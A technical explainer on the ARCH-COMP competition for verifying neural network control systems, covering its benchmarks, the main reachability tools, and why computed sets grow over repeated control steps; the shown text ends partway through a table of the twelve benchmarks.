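# The ARCH-COMP competition on neural network control systems: what has been verified, 2019 to 2026

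## What the competition asks a tool to prove

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for software that proves properties of continuous systems, whose state changes smoothly over time, and hybrid systems, which combine smooth change with sudden switches. It is part of the workshop Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH). Since 2019 its AINNCS category (Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems) has covered neural network control systems, which are physical systems in which a neural network computes the control input from the system's state. In the category's eighth edition, in 2026, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks, according to the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026).

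Engineers can test such a system by simulating it, but each simulation covers only one starting point. The AINNCS tools try to prove that a property holds for all of the infinitely many starting points in a range. The adaptive cruise control benchmark is the easiest example to follow.

### The cruise control benchmark

Two cars drive along a road. The one in front brakes, and the one behind (the "ego" car) has a neural network in charge of its acceleration. Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant, and here the plant is both cars together. Six variables describe it at any moment: a position, a speed and an acceleration for each car. Its state dimension is therefore six. Position changes at the rate v, speed changes at the rate a, and the acceleration of each car follows

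a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

where c is the commanded acceleration and the last term stands for air drag. The real acceleration lags the command by roughly half a second. For the car in front, c stays at −2 throughout. For the ego car, c is whatever the network puts out.

The network has five layers of 20 neurons. Every 0.1 s it receives the set speed (30), the desired time gap to the car ahead (1.4 s), the ego car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed, and it outputs the commanded acceleration. That command stays constant until the next evaluation, an arrangement called sample-and-hold. Sasaki and colleagues give no units for distance and speed, but the figures fit metres and metres per second, in which case the ego car travels about three metres between evaluations. One evaluation and the hold that follows it make one control step.

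All the AINNCS benchmarks share the general form

x′(t) = f(x(t), u(x, t))

with x for the state, u for the network's output and f for the plant's equations. The network's output changes the state, and the changed state is the network's next input. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, draw the line at this point. Open-loop verification asks whether a network's outputs have some property for a given set of inputs. Closed-loop verification asks where the network steers a moving system.

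A proof of this kind holds only for the equations in f, so its value for a real car depends on how well those equations describe the car. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, describe a cruise controller of the same shape, trained on a linear model of the cars. It worked quite well on that model, but its safety performance dropped significantly on a nonlinear one.

### Starting points, time and the property

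The tool has to cover every start in the initial set. For cruise control that set is a box:

| Variable | Lead car | Ego car |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
| Speed | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |
| Acceleration | 0 | 0 |

Four of the benchmark's six state variables start in an interval, and the other two start at an exact value. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the lead car's position, which has by far the widest interval.

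The property must hold for 5 s, which is the horizon. At one network evaluation every 0.1 s, that makes 50 control steps.

The property itself, the specification, requires the distance between the cars never to fall below a safe distance of 10 + 1.4 × (ego speed). At the start the ego car does 30 to 30.2, so the required distance is 52 to 52.28. The actual distance lies between 79 (lead car at 90, ego car at 11) and 100. Every start thus has at least 26.7 to spare. As the ego car slows down the requirement loosens, and at a speed of 25 it would be 45. Written as a condition on the state, the unsafe set contains all states with

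x_lead − x_ego − 1.4 v_ego < 10

and the tool must show that no trajectory enters it within 5 s. Sasaki and colleagues introduce this as a check for collisions, but the formula is much stricter. A car could violate it with 40 metres of clear road ahead.

By a rough hand calculation, the specification holds for the full 5 s even if the ego car simply keeps its speed. In the worst corner of the box, with the smallest gap, the slowest lead car and the fastest ego car, the gap after 5 s is still about 67, well above the required 52.28. The tool therefore mainly has to rule out that the network accelerates hard at the wrong moment. At the same constant speed, the car would violate the specification between the sixth and seventh second, so a proof for 5 s gives no assurance for 7 s.

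Cruise control has a safety specification, which requires the system to stay out of a bad region for the whole horizon. The other main kind of specification requires the system to reach a goal. In the unicycle benchmark, a simple car model with four state variables must reach a small box around the origin within 10 s. A few benchmarks combine the two. In the navigation task, a robot must avoid an obstacle for 6 s and be in its goal region at the end.

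A tool gives a verdict on each instance, which is one combination of benchmark, controller and specification. Some benchmarks have several instances because they come with more than one controller or starting condition. CORA's results for 2026 list 23 instances for the 12 benchmarks.

### From reachable sets to verdicts

All the states that the system can be in at a given time, when it starts anywhere in the initial set, form the reachable set at that time. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, write the definition for a system that moves in discrete steps as a recursion:

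R₀ = X₀, Rₜ₊₁ = f(Rₜ; π)

Here X₀ is the initial set, π is the controller, and f moves every state in the set forward by one step. The AINNCS benchmarks run in continuous time, so a tool also has to account for the states the plant passes through during each hold.

A tool that had the exact reachable sets could settle any instance, but computing them is intractable for nonlinear closed loops. Kochdumper and colleagues note that even for the network alone, with ReLU neurons (which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise), the exact set of outputs can consist of as many as 2ᵛ convex pieces, where v is the number of neurons. For the cruise control network, which has 100 neurons, that is about 10³⁰ pieces in the worst case, and the network runs 50 times.

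Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the reachable set and is usually larger. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states over the whole time horizon, neither does the reachable set, which proves the system safe over that horizon. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the over-approximation must lie entirely within the goal region, because if only part of it does, some trajectories might miss the goal.

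An over-approximation that touches the unsafe set proves neither that the system is safe nor that it is unsafe. Suppose that at some moment a tool has bounded the distance between the cars by 50 to 70 and the required distance by 45 to 52. The two ranges overlap, so these bounds allow a violation. But the trajectory with a gap of 50 may belong to a slow ego car that needs only 46. The bounds don't record which distance goes with which requirement, so the states in the overlap may be ones that no real trajectory visits. Everett and colleagues argue for tight sets for the same reason, since a loose one can fail to verify a system that meets its specification.

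A tool can return one of three verdicts. *Verified* means that it has proved the specification for the whole initial set. *Falsified* means that it has found a counterexample, and a single initial state that leads to a violation is enough. CROWN-Reach, for instance, falsified one version of the double pendulum benchmark by simulating it from one corner of the initial set. An ordinary simulation has numerical error, so CORA and JuliaReach also compute a guaranteed enclosure of the violating trajectory. *Unknown* means that the tool has found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

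On the cruise control benchmark, all four tools returned "verified" in 2026, immrax in 0.12 s, JuliaReach in 0.49 s, CROWN-Reach in 2.9 s and CORA in 3.2 s. The immrax result is for a slightly different problem, in which the network acts continuously instead of every 0.1 s.

An "unknown" result can come from a computation that finished but produced sets too large to decide anything. A timeout means that the computation was stopped before it finished, and in this competition that is usually not the reason for an unknown. In 2026 CORA returned "unknown" on the other version of the double pendulum after 5.6 s. CROWN-Reach verified the same instance in 67 s and JuliaReach in 825 s, both after splitting the initial set into smaller boxes. CORA's sets were too coarse at the settings its developers had chosen, and more time would not have changed the result. An unknown therefore reflects the tool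 and its settings on that instance, and gives very little information about whether the controller is safe.

### The rules

AINNCS has no winner and awards no points. Sasaki and colleagues state that it aims to show the landscape of existing tools rather than rank them. The participants agree on the benchmarks in a forum on the ARCH website, where anyone can register. They concede that this took compromises and that the selection may suit some tools better than others. The 2026 competition reused the 2025 benchmarks, which had been reused from 2024 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*).

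Each tool's developers also choose its settings, and can choose different ones for each benchmark. CORA's team reports tuning the parameters for all benchmarks to balance precision against computing time. JuliaReach's error tolerance ranges from a billionth on the single pendulum to 0.5 on spacecraft docking. The code is public, and since 2023 the organisers have run all tools on the same server, so others can check the results. But the results measure how far a tool gets on a familiar problem when its own developers choose the settings. Someone who applies the same tool to a new controller may not have the same success at the first attempt.

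### How VNN-COMP differs

A sister competition, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), has run every year since 2020 and covers the open-loop problem, in which the network runs once, without a plant or a time horizon. A typical task is to determine whether an image classifier gives the same answer when every pixel may change by a small amount.

VNN-COMP's rules are also much closer to those of a contest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) defines an instance as a network, a property and a timeout. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns zero. The timeouts within one benchmark may total at most six hours. Participants had to fix their tools' parameters before the organisers published the final test sets. The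 2026 AINNCS report mentions no time limit, and CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes to verify the quadrotor benchmark.

The heavy penalty exists because verifiers, like other programs, can have bugs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. AINNCS has no such penalty. Its main protection against a false "verified" is that several tools work on the same instance, so a disagreement would show.

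VNN-COMP uses much larger networks than AINNCS. Its largest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of the instances for that network alter only a single pixel. No AINNCS controller has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. CORA has entered both competitions, and CROWN-Reach builds on α,β-CROWN, the tool that won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026, so the difference in size does not mean that the AINNCS tools are simply further behind. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that part of the remaining difficulty comes from the repeated interaction between network and plant, which is absent when a network runs once.

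The two competitions overlap slightly. A VNN-COMP benchmark called cersyve takes nine control tasks with two to six state variables and combines the plant's equations, the controller and a "safety certificate" into one network. The certificate is itself a network that marks out a region of states. A tool must prove that the region contains only permitted states and that a system inside it stays inside. If both hold, the system remains safe indefinitely, so the tool doesn't have to follow it through 50 control steps. However, someone must first find a certificate for which the proof succeeds. AINNCS requires no certificate. Tools receive the plant, the controller, the initial set and the specification, and those listed for 2026 follow the set of possible states forward from one control step to the next.

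## Why computed sets grow over repeated control steps

A tool follows a set forward by repeating the same short computation for every control step. Wang, Zhou and colleagues write this computation as a loop in *POLAR-Express* (2023), their paper on a tool of the same name. At the start of a step, the tool has a set that contains every state the plant can be in. It computes a range that contains every output the network can give on that set. It then computes a flowpipe, the set of states the plant passes through while any of those outputs is held until the next evaluation. The end of the flowpipe becomes the starting set for the next step. On the cruise control benchmark, the tool repeats this loop 50 times and checks the specification against every piece of flowpipe.

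At each control step, the tool adds some states to the computed set that no real trajectory reaches. The next step starts from the whole set, so the tool has to follow these extra states too, and it adds new ones around them. These errors therefore accumulate in closed-loop verification, whereas an open-loop verifier makes this kind of error only once.

The extra states have two main causes, the wrapping effect and the dependency problem, both of which are older than neural network control. *Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* (2016) describes them as possibly the most severe difficulties in computing with sets.

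### The wrapping effect

The simplest way to store a set of states is as a box, with one interval for each variable. The sides of a box are parallel to the axes, so a box can't turn with the system. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) shows the consequence with a classic example by Ramon Moore, a founder of interval arithmetic. The plant is

x′ = y, y′ = −x

which describes a frictionless oscillator. Its states circle the origin at a constant rate. The initial set is a square with sides of 0.1, and this square turns as time passes but never changes size.

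Suppose a tool draws a new box after every 45 degrees of rotation. After the first step, the true square stands on one corner, and the smallest box around it has sides of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. The tool then rotates this larger box by another 45 degrees and draws a new box around it, which multiplies the sides by √2 again. After eight steps, the true square is back where it began, but the computed box has sides of 1.6. After ten steps, the box is (√2)¹⁰ = 32 times as wide as the square inside it.

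Drawing boxes more often makes this worse. A turn by a small angle θ multiplies the width by cos θ + sin θ, which is only 1.075 for 4.5 degrees. But a full turn then takes 80 steps, so the width grows about 335-fold instead of 16-fold.

The computed set for a system can keep growing even when the system itself settles. Revol's *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) gives the example of a small digital filter. Each new value is 1.8 times the last value, minus 0.9 times the value before that, plus a nearly constant input. In ordinary arithmetic the filter settles near 14. When Revol repeated the calculation with intervals, starting from a value between 1 and 1.1, the computed interval was 117 wide after 10 steps, about 7 × 10¹⁵ after 50 and about 4 × 10¹⁷⁰ after 500. The interval grows because true values partly cancel in a subtraction, but the widths of two intervals always add. The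 widths therefore follow the same formula with a plus in front of the 0.9. In the long run, deviations in the real filter shrink by about 5% a step, while the widths grow by a factor of 2.2.

More state variables can also increase wrapping. A bound in Revol's paper implies that one rotation can widen a box by a factor of up to √n in n dimensions, or about 1.4 for two variables and 3.5 for twelve.

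The usual remedy is to let the box turn with the flow. Lohner's method, which Revol compares with several others, does this by choosing new axes at every step. For a linear system like the filter, the box's widths then follow the system's true growth or decay to within a constant factor. *Asymptotically minimal contractors based on the centered form* (2023) lists other shapes that follow a set more closely than boxes do, including the zonotopes that CORA and JuliaReach build on.

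### Losing the link between state and control

Even with a better shape, the computed set can grow if the tool does not track which control belongs to which state. For example, if a plant has one variable, x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), and its controller outputs u = −0.5x, every step halves x. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 one step later.

A tool that analyses the controller and plant separately finds that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. It adds this range to the range of x, −1 to 1, and gets −1.5 to 1.5. This result includes the case where x = 1 and u = 0.5, although the controller never outputs 0.5 when x = 1. After ten steps, the true set has shrunk to about a thousandth of its initial size, while the computed set has grown to about 58 times that size.

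The same thing can happen in cruise control. A sensible controller brakes when the gap is small and may accelerate when the gap is large. A tool that tracks only the range of gaps and the range of commands must also allow for a car that accelerates when it is close to the car in front.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence of how much losing correlations matters in practice. Their baseline combined two existing programs, α,β-CROWN for the network and Flow* for the plant, in a way that only bounded ranges. On 30 instances, it proved no property and refuted two. POLAR-Express, which expresses state and control as functions of the same initial state, proved 26 and refuted the other four. Lost correlations don't explain the whole gap, because the programs differ in other ways and the developers of POLAR-Express chose the settings for both. Still, the baseline could not prove even the easy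 instances, although both of its component programs are strong.

### How the errors compound

Let w(k) be the width of the computed set after k control steps. A simple model of its growth is

w(k+1) ≤ λ w(k) + ε

Here λ is the factor by which one step multiplies the width that is already there, and ε is the new error that the step adds, for instance because the tool only approximates the network. Over k steps this gives

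w(k) ≤ λᵏ w(0) + ε (λᵏ − 1) / (λ − 1)

In the one-variable example, λ is 1.5 if the tool treats state and control separately. If it instead records that u lies within 0.01 of −0.5x, λ is 0.5, ε is 0.02, and the width settles at 0.04. The plant and controller are the same in both cases, so λ depends on the tool as well as the system.

If λ is even slightly above 1, the width of the computed set depends heavily on the number of steps. With λ = 1.02, a value invented for this example, the initial width grows by a factor of about 2.7 over 50 control steps, and the set can still meet a specification with some slack. Over 500 steps, the length of the cart-pole benchmark, the factor is about 20,000. The added errors total about 85 ε after 50 steps and about a million ε after 500. With λ = 0.98, they would never exceed 50 ε.

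The developers of immrax proved a continuous-time version of this bound for boxes. It appears in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023). If there are no outside disturbances, the distance between the computed bounds and a true trajectory after time t is at most

eᶜᵗ × (initial distance) + ℓ (eᶜᵗ − 1) / c × (error in the network's bounds)

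where c is the rate at which the computed box expands and ℓ measures how strongly the plant responds to the control. If c is negative, the effect of the initial width dies out. The proof assumes that the network acts continuously.

They also give an upper bound for c: the plant's own expansion rate plus ℓ times the steepness of the network (how much its output can change when its input changes a little). The steepness term is added even if the controller stabilises the plant. Two controllers that control the plant equally well can therefore have very different guarantees, with the less steep network getting the better one.

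Time in this formula is measured in seconds, not control steps. A hypothetical λ of 1.02 per 0.1 s corresponds to a c of about 0.2 per second. If the controller ran twice as often, eᶜᵗ would stay the same for a given c. But the tool would approximate the network twice as often, and it might also wrap the set twice as often. The extra growth from a high control frequency therefore depends on how much error the tool adds at each evaluation. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this growth is considerable on cart-pole.

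Both formulas give upper bounds, and in a nonlinear system λ and ε are not constant, so neither formula can be used to predict the verification result for a particular benchmark. A wider set covers more of the plant's curvature and more of the kinks in a ReLU network, so the approximations get worse as the set grows. A computed set can therefore stay small for many steps and then become very large within a few.

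### Splitting and what it costs

Smaller sets cause smaller errors, so a tool can cut the initial set into boxes and follow each one separately. The union of the results still contains every reachable state. When a tool replaces a smooth curve with a straight line, the error falls roughly with the square of the set's width, so halving the width leaves about a quarter of the error. At the kink of a ReLU neuron, the error falls only in proportion to the width.

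The price depends on the number of uncertain dimensions. If a tool cuts each of d uncertain dimensions into m parts, it gets mᵈ boxes:

| Uncertain dimensions | 2 parts each | 4 parts each | 8 parts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 6 | 64 | 4,096 | 262,144 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 68.7 billion |

A state variable that starts at an exact value needs no cuts, so it doesn't count towards d. A tool can also cut some dimensions more finely than others. On the less robust double pendulum, which has four uncertain dimensions, CROWN-Reach used 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 225 boxes and JuliaReach used 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 72. On the quadrotor, which has six uncertain dimensions, CROWN-Reach used only 1,024. The boxes are independent, so a tool can work on many of them at once.

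Following one set through a plant with more state variables takes far less computation than splitting the set into boxes. According to Revol, the computation in Lohner's method scales with the number of steps times the cube of the dimension, so going from six state variables to twelve would make each step take about eight times as much. If each uncertain dimension is split into four parts, going from six uncertain dimensions to twelve would multiply the number of boxes by 4,096. A plant with twelve state variables may therefore still be within reach, but it requires a very large amount of computation if most of those variables are uncertain and the tool can't manage without splitting.

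Splitting also works poorly over long horizons. With λ = 1.02, halving the initial width offsets 35 control steps of growth. To get from 50 steps to 500 at the same final width, a tool would need to split each dimension into about 7,400 parts, or 3 × 10¹⁵ boxes for four uncertain dimensions. Real tools would need fewer boxes, because smaller boxes also lower λ and ε, but the number still rises very quickly.

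Harapanahalli and colleagues measured how much of the benefit comes from the network's bounds alone. They ran a vehicle model with four state variables for five control steps, using a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Halving every dimension twice gave 256 boxes. When they bounded the network once for each group of 16 boxes, the box around the final set had a volume of 1.99, and the run took 1.9 s. Bounding the network separately for every box reduced the volume to 0.80 but took 4.3 s. An adaptive version, which splits a box only when it is about to become too wide, reached 0.79 in 3.3 s. In this example, loose bounds on the network therefore accounted for more than half of the 1.99 volume.

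### What NP-completeness does and doesn't imply

Sasaki and colleagues mention that neural network verification is NP-complete. For ReLU networks, the result is about deciding whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method always finds one, or rules one out, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

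The difficulty comes from neurons whose input can be either positive or negative. A verifier can treat the two cases separately, and in each case the neuron is exactly linear. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes this as one of the two standard ways to split an open-loop problem, the other being to split the input region. Each such neuron can double the number of cases, which produces the 2ᵛ pieces of the exact output set. A neuron whose input keeps the same sign over the whole set does not need to be split, and the smaller the set, the more neurons are of this kind.

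NP-completeness has little bearing on the AINNCS controllers because it concerns how the worst case grows with network size, and these networks are small. It also applies to exact answers, whereas the tools here compute bounds and leave some instances unknown. For typical bounding methods, the computation needed for one pass through the network grows only polynomially with its size.

The result also leaves out the plant, for which the theoretical limits are stricter. Wang and colleagues point out that exact reachability is undecidable for general nonlinear systems, so no algorithm can settle every case, however long it runs. Neither result explains why a tool verifies one small controller and fails on another of the same size. The growth of the computed set is a better guide to that difference.

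### Zonotopes and CORA

The way a tool stores its sets largely determines how much wrapping it suffers and which correlations survive. A zonotope is a set of the form

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β_q g_q, with every β between −1 and 1

where c is the centre and the vectors g, called generators, say in which directions the set extends. A box is a zonotope whose generators are parallel to the axes. To rotate a zonotope, a tool only has to rotate its centre and generators, so Moore's square stays a square of the right size.

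The β factors also record correlations. In the one-variable example, a tool can write x = β₁ and u = −0.5β₁ + 0.01β₂. Both contain β₁, so their sum is 0.5β₁ + 0.01β₂, and the set shrinks as it should. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) bases its method on tracking correlations this way, with symbols shared between the network and the plant.

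Zonotopes can express only linear relations, and they are always convex, without dents or bends. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products and powers of the factors. Kochdumper and colleagues define them as

c + Σᵢ (α₁^E(1,i) · α₂^E(2,i) · … · αₚ^E(p,i)) Gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼHⱼ

where G and H are generators, the exponents E are whole numbers and all factors lie between −1 and 1. The α factors can appear in several terms and so tie them together, while each β appears in only one. Without the α terms this is an ordinary zonotope. With them it can bend. The points (α, α²), for example, form a piece of a parabola.

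CORA takes such a set through the network layer by layer. For each neuron, it finds the range of possible inputs, replaces the activation function on that range with a polynomial, applies the polynomial exactly, and adds an interval for the approximation error. For a ReLU neuron with inputs from −1 to 1, Kochdumper and colleagues' quadratic approximation is (x + 1)²/4, which is too high by at most 0.25 and never too low. An ordinary zonotope can at best use the line 0.5x + 0.25, which is off by up to 0.25 in both directions, so its error band is twice as wide. However, the polynomial description gets longer with each layer, and for deep networks Kochdumper and colleagues advise shortening it regularly. Shortening keeps the result sound but makes the set larger.

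Other researchers disagree about how to classify CORA. Akinwande and colleagues put it among the tools that analyse network and plant jointly, while Wang and colleagues put it among those that only bound ranges, since its factors are not the variables of the initial state. These descriptions are compatible because shared factors can link the control to the current state, even nonlinearly, without recording exactly which initial state either came from.

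### Taylor models and JuliaReach

A Taylor model consists of a polynomial p and an interval I, called the remainder, such that

f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in a given region

Near zero, for example, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) stays within 0.0002 of 0.5 + 0.25x − 0.0208x³. The polynomial preserves the correlations, and the remainder bounds the polynomial's error.

If x stands for the initial state, a Taylor model gives every later state as an approximate function of x. POLAR-Express works this way, so it can keep correlations across many control steps. But the remainder is still a box, and Wang and colleagues note that it is subject to wrapping like any other box. To limit this, they delay converting remainders to intervals as the remainders pass through the network. Once the remainder grows larger than the polynomial part, most of the advantage of using a Taylor model is lost.

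JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network, which preserve linear relations between neurons, and Taylor models for the plant, which track how the state during a hold depends on the state at the start of the hold. It must convert between the two formats at every control step. Wang and colleagues count JuliaReach among the tools that combine separate analyses of network and plant, and they consider that such tools track dependencies only lightly.

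JuliaReach's developers can choose how many terms the polynomials keep in time and in the state variables. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the order in the state variables is 1 in all the settings the developers list for 2026. The polynomials are therefore linear in the state, and the remainder contains all the curvature. This reduces computation but makes small initial boxes more useful, and JuliaReach split the initial set on several benchmarks.

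### Linear bounds and CROWN-Reach

CROWN-Reach handles the network with linear bound propagation, the technique behind α,β-CROWN. For a given region of inputs, it finds matrices W and vectors b such that

W₁x + b₁ ≤ network(x) ≤ W₂x + b₂

CROWN encloses each neuron's activation function between two straight lines and combines the lines layer by layer. For a ReLU neuron with inputs from −1 to 1, the upper line is 0.5x + 0.5, and the lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. α-CROWN refines the method by searching for the slopes that give the tightest final bound. The computation is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very fast.

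Since the bounds are functions of x rather than two numbers, they preserve the linear part of the relation between state and control. Any nonlinear part goes into the gap between the upper and lower bounds, so that part of the correlation is lost. CROWN-Reach uses Flow* to compute Taylor models for the plant and combines them symbolically with the linear bounds. Its components are similar to those of the baseline that proved nothing in Wang and colleagues' tests, but CROWN-Reach passes on formulas instead of ranges.

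CROWN-Reach compensates for this by splitting the initial set and running the pieces in parallel. According to Akinwande and colleagues, analyzing the network separately lets a tool handle larger networks but requires it to combine two different kinds of approximation. Their tool, CLIPPER, puts the plant and network into one graph of linear bounds to preserve correlations across control steps.

### Star sets and NNV

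NNV took part in 2025 but not in 2026. It uses star sets, which have the form

c + α₁v₁ + … + α_q v_q, for all α that satisfy Cα ≤ d

A star set looks like a zonotope, except that its factors must satisfy linear inequalities, given by the matrix C and the vector d, instead of ranging freely between −1 and 1. It can therefore describe any bounded convex shape with flat sides.

Star sets suit ReLU networks well. If a neuron's input can have either sign, NNV can split the set where the input is zero. Each half is again a star set on which the neuron is linear, so the result is exact. However, the number of sets can double with every such neuron. Kochdumper and colleagues explain that early closed-loop methods of this kind had to merge the pieces again, some of them into boxes, and often lost much of their precision. The alternative is to keep a single set and enclose the ReLU function in a triangle,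 which adds one factor and a few inequalities per neuron. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list both an exact and an over-approximate mode for NNV.

Star sets keep linear relations between the network's inputs and outputs, including inequalities that a zonotope can't express. For nonlinear plants, NNV relies on CORA, with a translation program called HyST. What NNV and CORA pass to each other then determines how much of the relation between state and control is kept over a full control step.

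### Embedding systems and immrax

immrax replaces the infinitely many trajectories of the plant by a single trajectory of a larger system. For a plant with n state variables, this embedding system has 2n variables, a lower and an upper bound for each original one. Harapanahalli and colleagues write it, without disturbances, as

lower′ = d(lower, upper), upper′ = d(upper, lower)

The function d ensures that each bound moves at least as fast as any trajectory that could cross it. immrax therefore needs to simulate this system only once to bound the reachable set.

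To compute how a variable's upper bound changes, a tool needs to consider only the states where the variable equals that bound, which form one face of the box. immrax can evaluate linear bounds on the network for just that face. For example, if the plant is x′ = x + u and the control is u = −2x, then x′ = −x and x shrinks. On the upper face, where x = X, the control is −2X, and the upper bound correctly falls at the rate X. If the tool instead bounds the control over the whole box, from −X to X, u could be as large as 2X, and the upper bound would rise at the rate 3X.

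Evaluating face by face thus preserves much of the link between state and control, but the box still can't rotate or represent correlations between state variables. immrax verified cruise control with this method. For TORA, attitude control and the navigation task, it used a newer method, which Sasaki and colleagues describe briefly. The newer method tracks a polytope, a shape bounded by flat faces, and computes how the faces move from a linear approximation of the system around one central trajectory. Because the faces can tilt, the polytope can capture linear relations between state variables, which reduces wrapping compared with a box.

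## The benchmarks, from two to twelve state variables

The tools' results all come from a small set of benchmarks, which limits the conclusions they support. For example, if no benchmark has a network with 10,000 neurons, solving every benchmark doesn't show that a tool can handle a network that large.

### From five problems to twelve

*ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) lists five benchmarks for the first edition. Two were cruise control and a cart-pole, in which a moving cart has to balance a pole. The other three were named Sherlock-Benchmark-7, 9 and 10, after Sherlock, one of the three tools that took part. Benchmark 7 had the smallest plant of the five, with three state variables. The plant came from a 2012 paper on control design, and a neural network replaced the paper's own controller. Benchmark 9, a cart that oscillates on a spring, came from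 a 1996 control theory paper and is now called TORA. Benchmark 10 is the unicycle.

The second edition, described in *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2020), kept cruise control, TORA and the unicycle and added four problems: a single pendulum, a double pendulum, an airplane and VerticalCAS, which warns pilots of possible collisions. The single pendulum was the suite's first plant with only two state variables. Chelsea Sidrane, a developer of the tool OVERT, co-wrote the document that defines the pendulums and the airplane. These three benchmarks, like the Sherlock problems, came from people who also entered a tool.

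Two benchmarks from 2019, the cart-pole and Sherlock-Benchmark-7, did not appear in 2020. The cart-pole may have been dropped because it was too hard to verify. Its network had two outputs, and the controller pushed the cart left or right with full force depending on which output was larger. If some states in a set lead to a push left and others to a push right, a tool has to follow both cases, so the number of paths can double at every control step. Two of the three tools produced no result, and the third, Verisig, covered only the first half-second. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues concluded that no feasible method existed for such systems. NNV ran out of memory on Sherlock-Benchmark-7, but Sherlock verified it, so difficulty alone doesn't explain its removal.

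The third edition reused the seven problems of 2020 (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2021, *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report*). The 2022 edition added attitude control, a quadrotor and spacecraft docking, which made ten (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022, *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*). By 2024 the navigation task and a new cart-pole had brought the total to twelve, and the organisers have kept the same twelve since. The new cart-pole has different equations from the old one because its controller sets the cart's acceleration directly instead of applying a force.

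The number of problems has grown much more than their size. The largest plant went from six state variables to twelve in 2020, and no later benchmark has exceeded that. Sasaki and colleagues give limits of a thousand neurons and five hidden layers for the networks of 2026, and the networks that the tools analysed in 2019 were already within those limits. The original cruise control benchmark came with four networks, which had 3, 5, 7 and 10 hidden layers. Running the tools on all four would have shown how network depth affects the tools when the plant stays the same. But from 2020 on, the organisers evaluated only the network with five hidden layers.

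Three problems have also changed since 2022 while keeping their names:

- The single pendulum used to start at an angle of 1.0 to 1.2 rad, and now starts at 1.0 to 1.175 rad.
- The double pendulum's state variables had to stay between −1 and 1.7 with one controller and between −0.5 and 1.5 with the other. The limits are now −1.7 to 2 and −1.5 to 1.5.
- The airplane could drift sideways by up to 0.5, and can now drift by up to 1.

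These changes can alter the correct verdict. The single pendulum violated its specification from the top corner of the old initial set, but it satisfies the specification when the starting range ends 0.025 rad (1.4 degrees) lower, as several tools have proved. If a verdict on one of these problems changed from "falsified" to "verified" after 2022, the tool may not have improved. Misprints can also mislead. In their 2020 report, Johnson and colleagues gave the single pendulum's time window as 10 to 20 s, which would mean 400 control steps. They corrected it the following year to 0.5 to 1 s, or 20 steps.

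### The twelve current benchmarks

The table follows Sasaki and colleagues' definitions, except that the layer size of TORA's ReLU network comes from the earlier reports. Cart-pole's control period is the value they call the controller's latency. "3 × 64" means three hidden layers with 64 neurons each.

| Benchmark | State dimension | Uncertain dimensions | Width of initial set | Control period | Horizon | Control steps | Network | Specification |
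|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 | angle 0.175, angular velocity 0.2 | 0.05 s | 1 s | 20 | not stated | angle between 0 and 1 from 0.5 s on |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advisory | 1 | altitude 4 ft | 1 s | 10 s | 10 | nine networks, each 5 × 20, ReLU | more than 100 ft of vertical separation at every step |
| TORA, ReLU | 4 | 4 | 0.1 each | 1 s | 20 s | 20 | 3 × 100, ReLU | all variables within ±2 |
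| TORA, two other controllers | 4 | 4 | 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.5 s | 5 s | 10 | 3 × 20, sigmoid or ReLU with tanh output | reach a goal region |
| Unicycle | 4 | 4 | positions 0.05, heading and speed 0.01 | 0.2 s | 10 s | 50 | 1 × 500, ReLU | reach a box around the origin |
| Double pendulum, less robust | 4 | 4 | 0.3 each | 0.05 s | 1 s | 20 | not stated | all variables between −1.7 and 2 |
| Double pendulum, more robust | 4 | 4 | 0.3 each | 0.02 s | 0.4 s | 20 | not stated | all variables within ±1.5 |
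| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 4 | positions 36, velocities 0.56 | 1 s | 40 s | 40 | 2 × 256, tanh | speed below a limit that depends on distance |
| Navigation task | 4 | 2 | positions 0.2 | 0.2 s | 6 s | 30 | 2 × 64, ReLU with tanh output | avoid an obstacle, end in the goal region |
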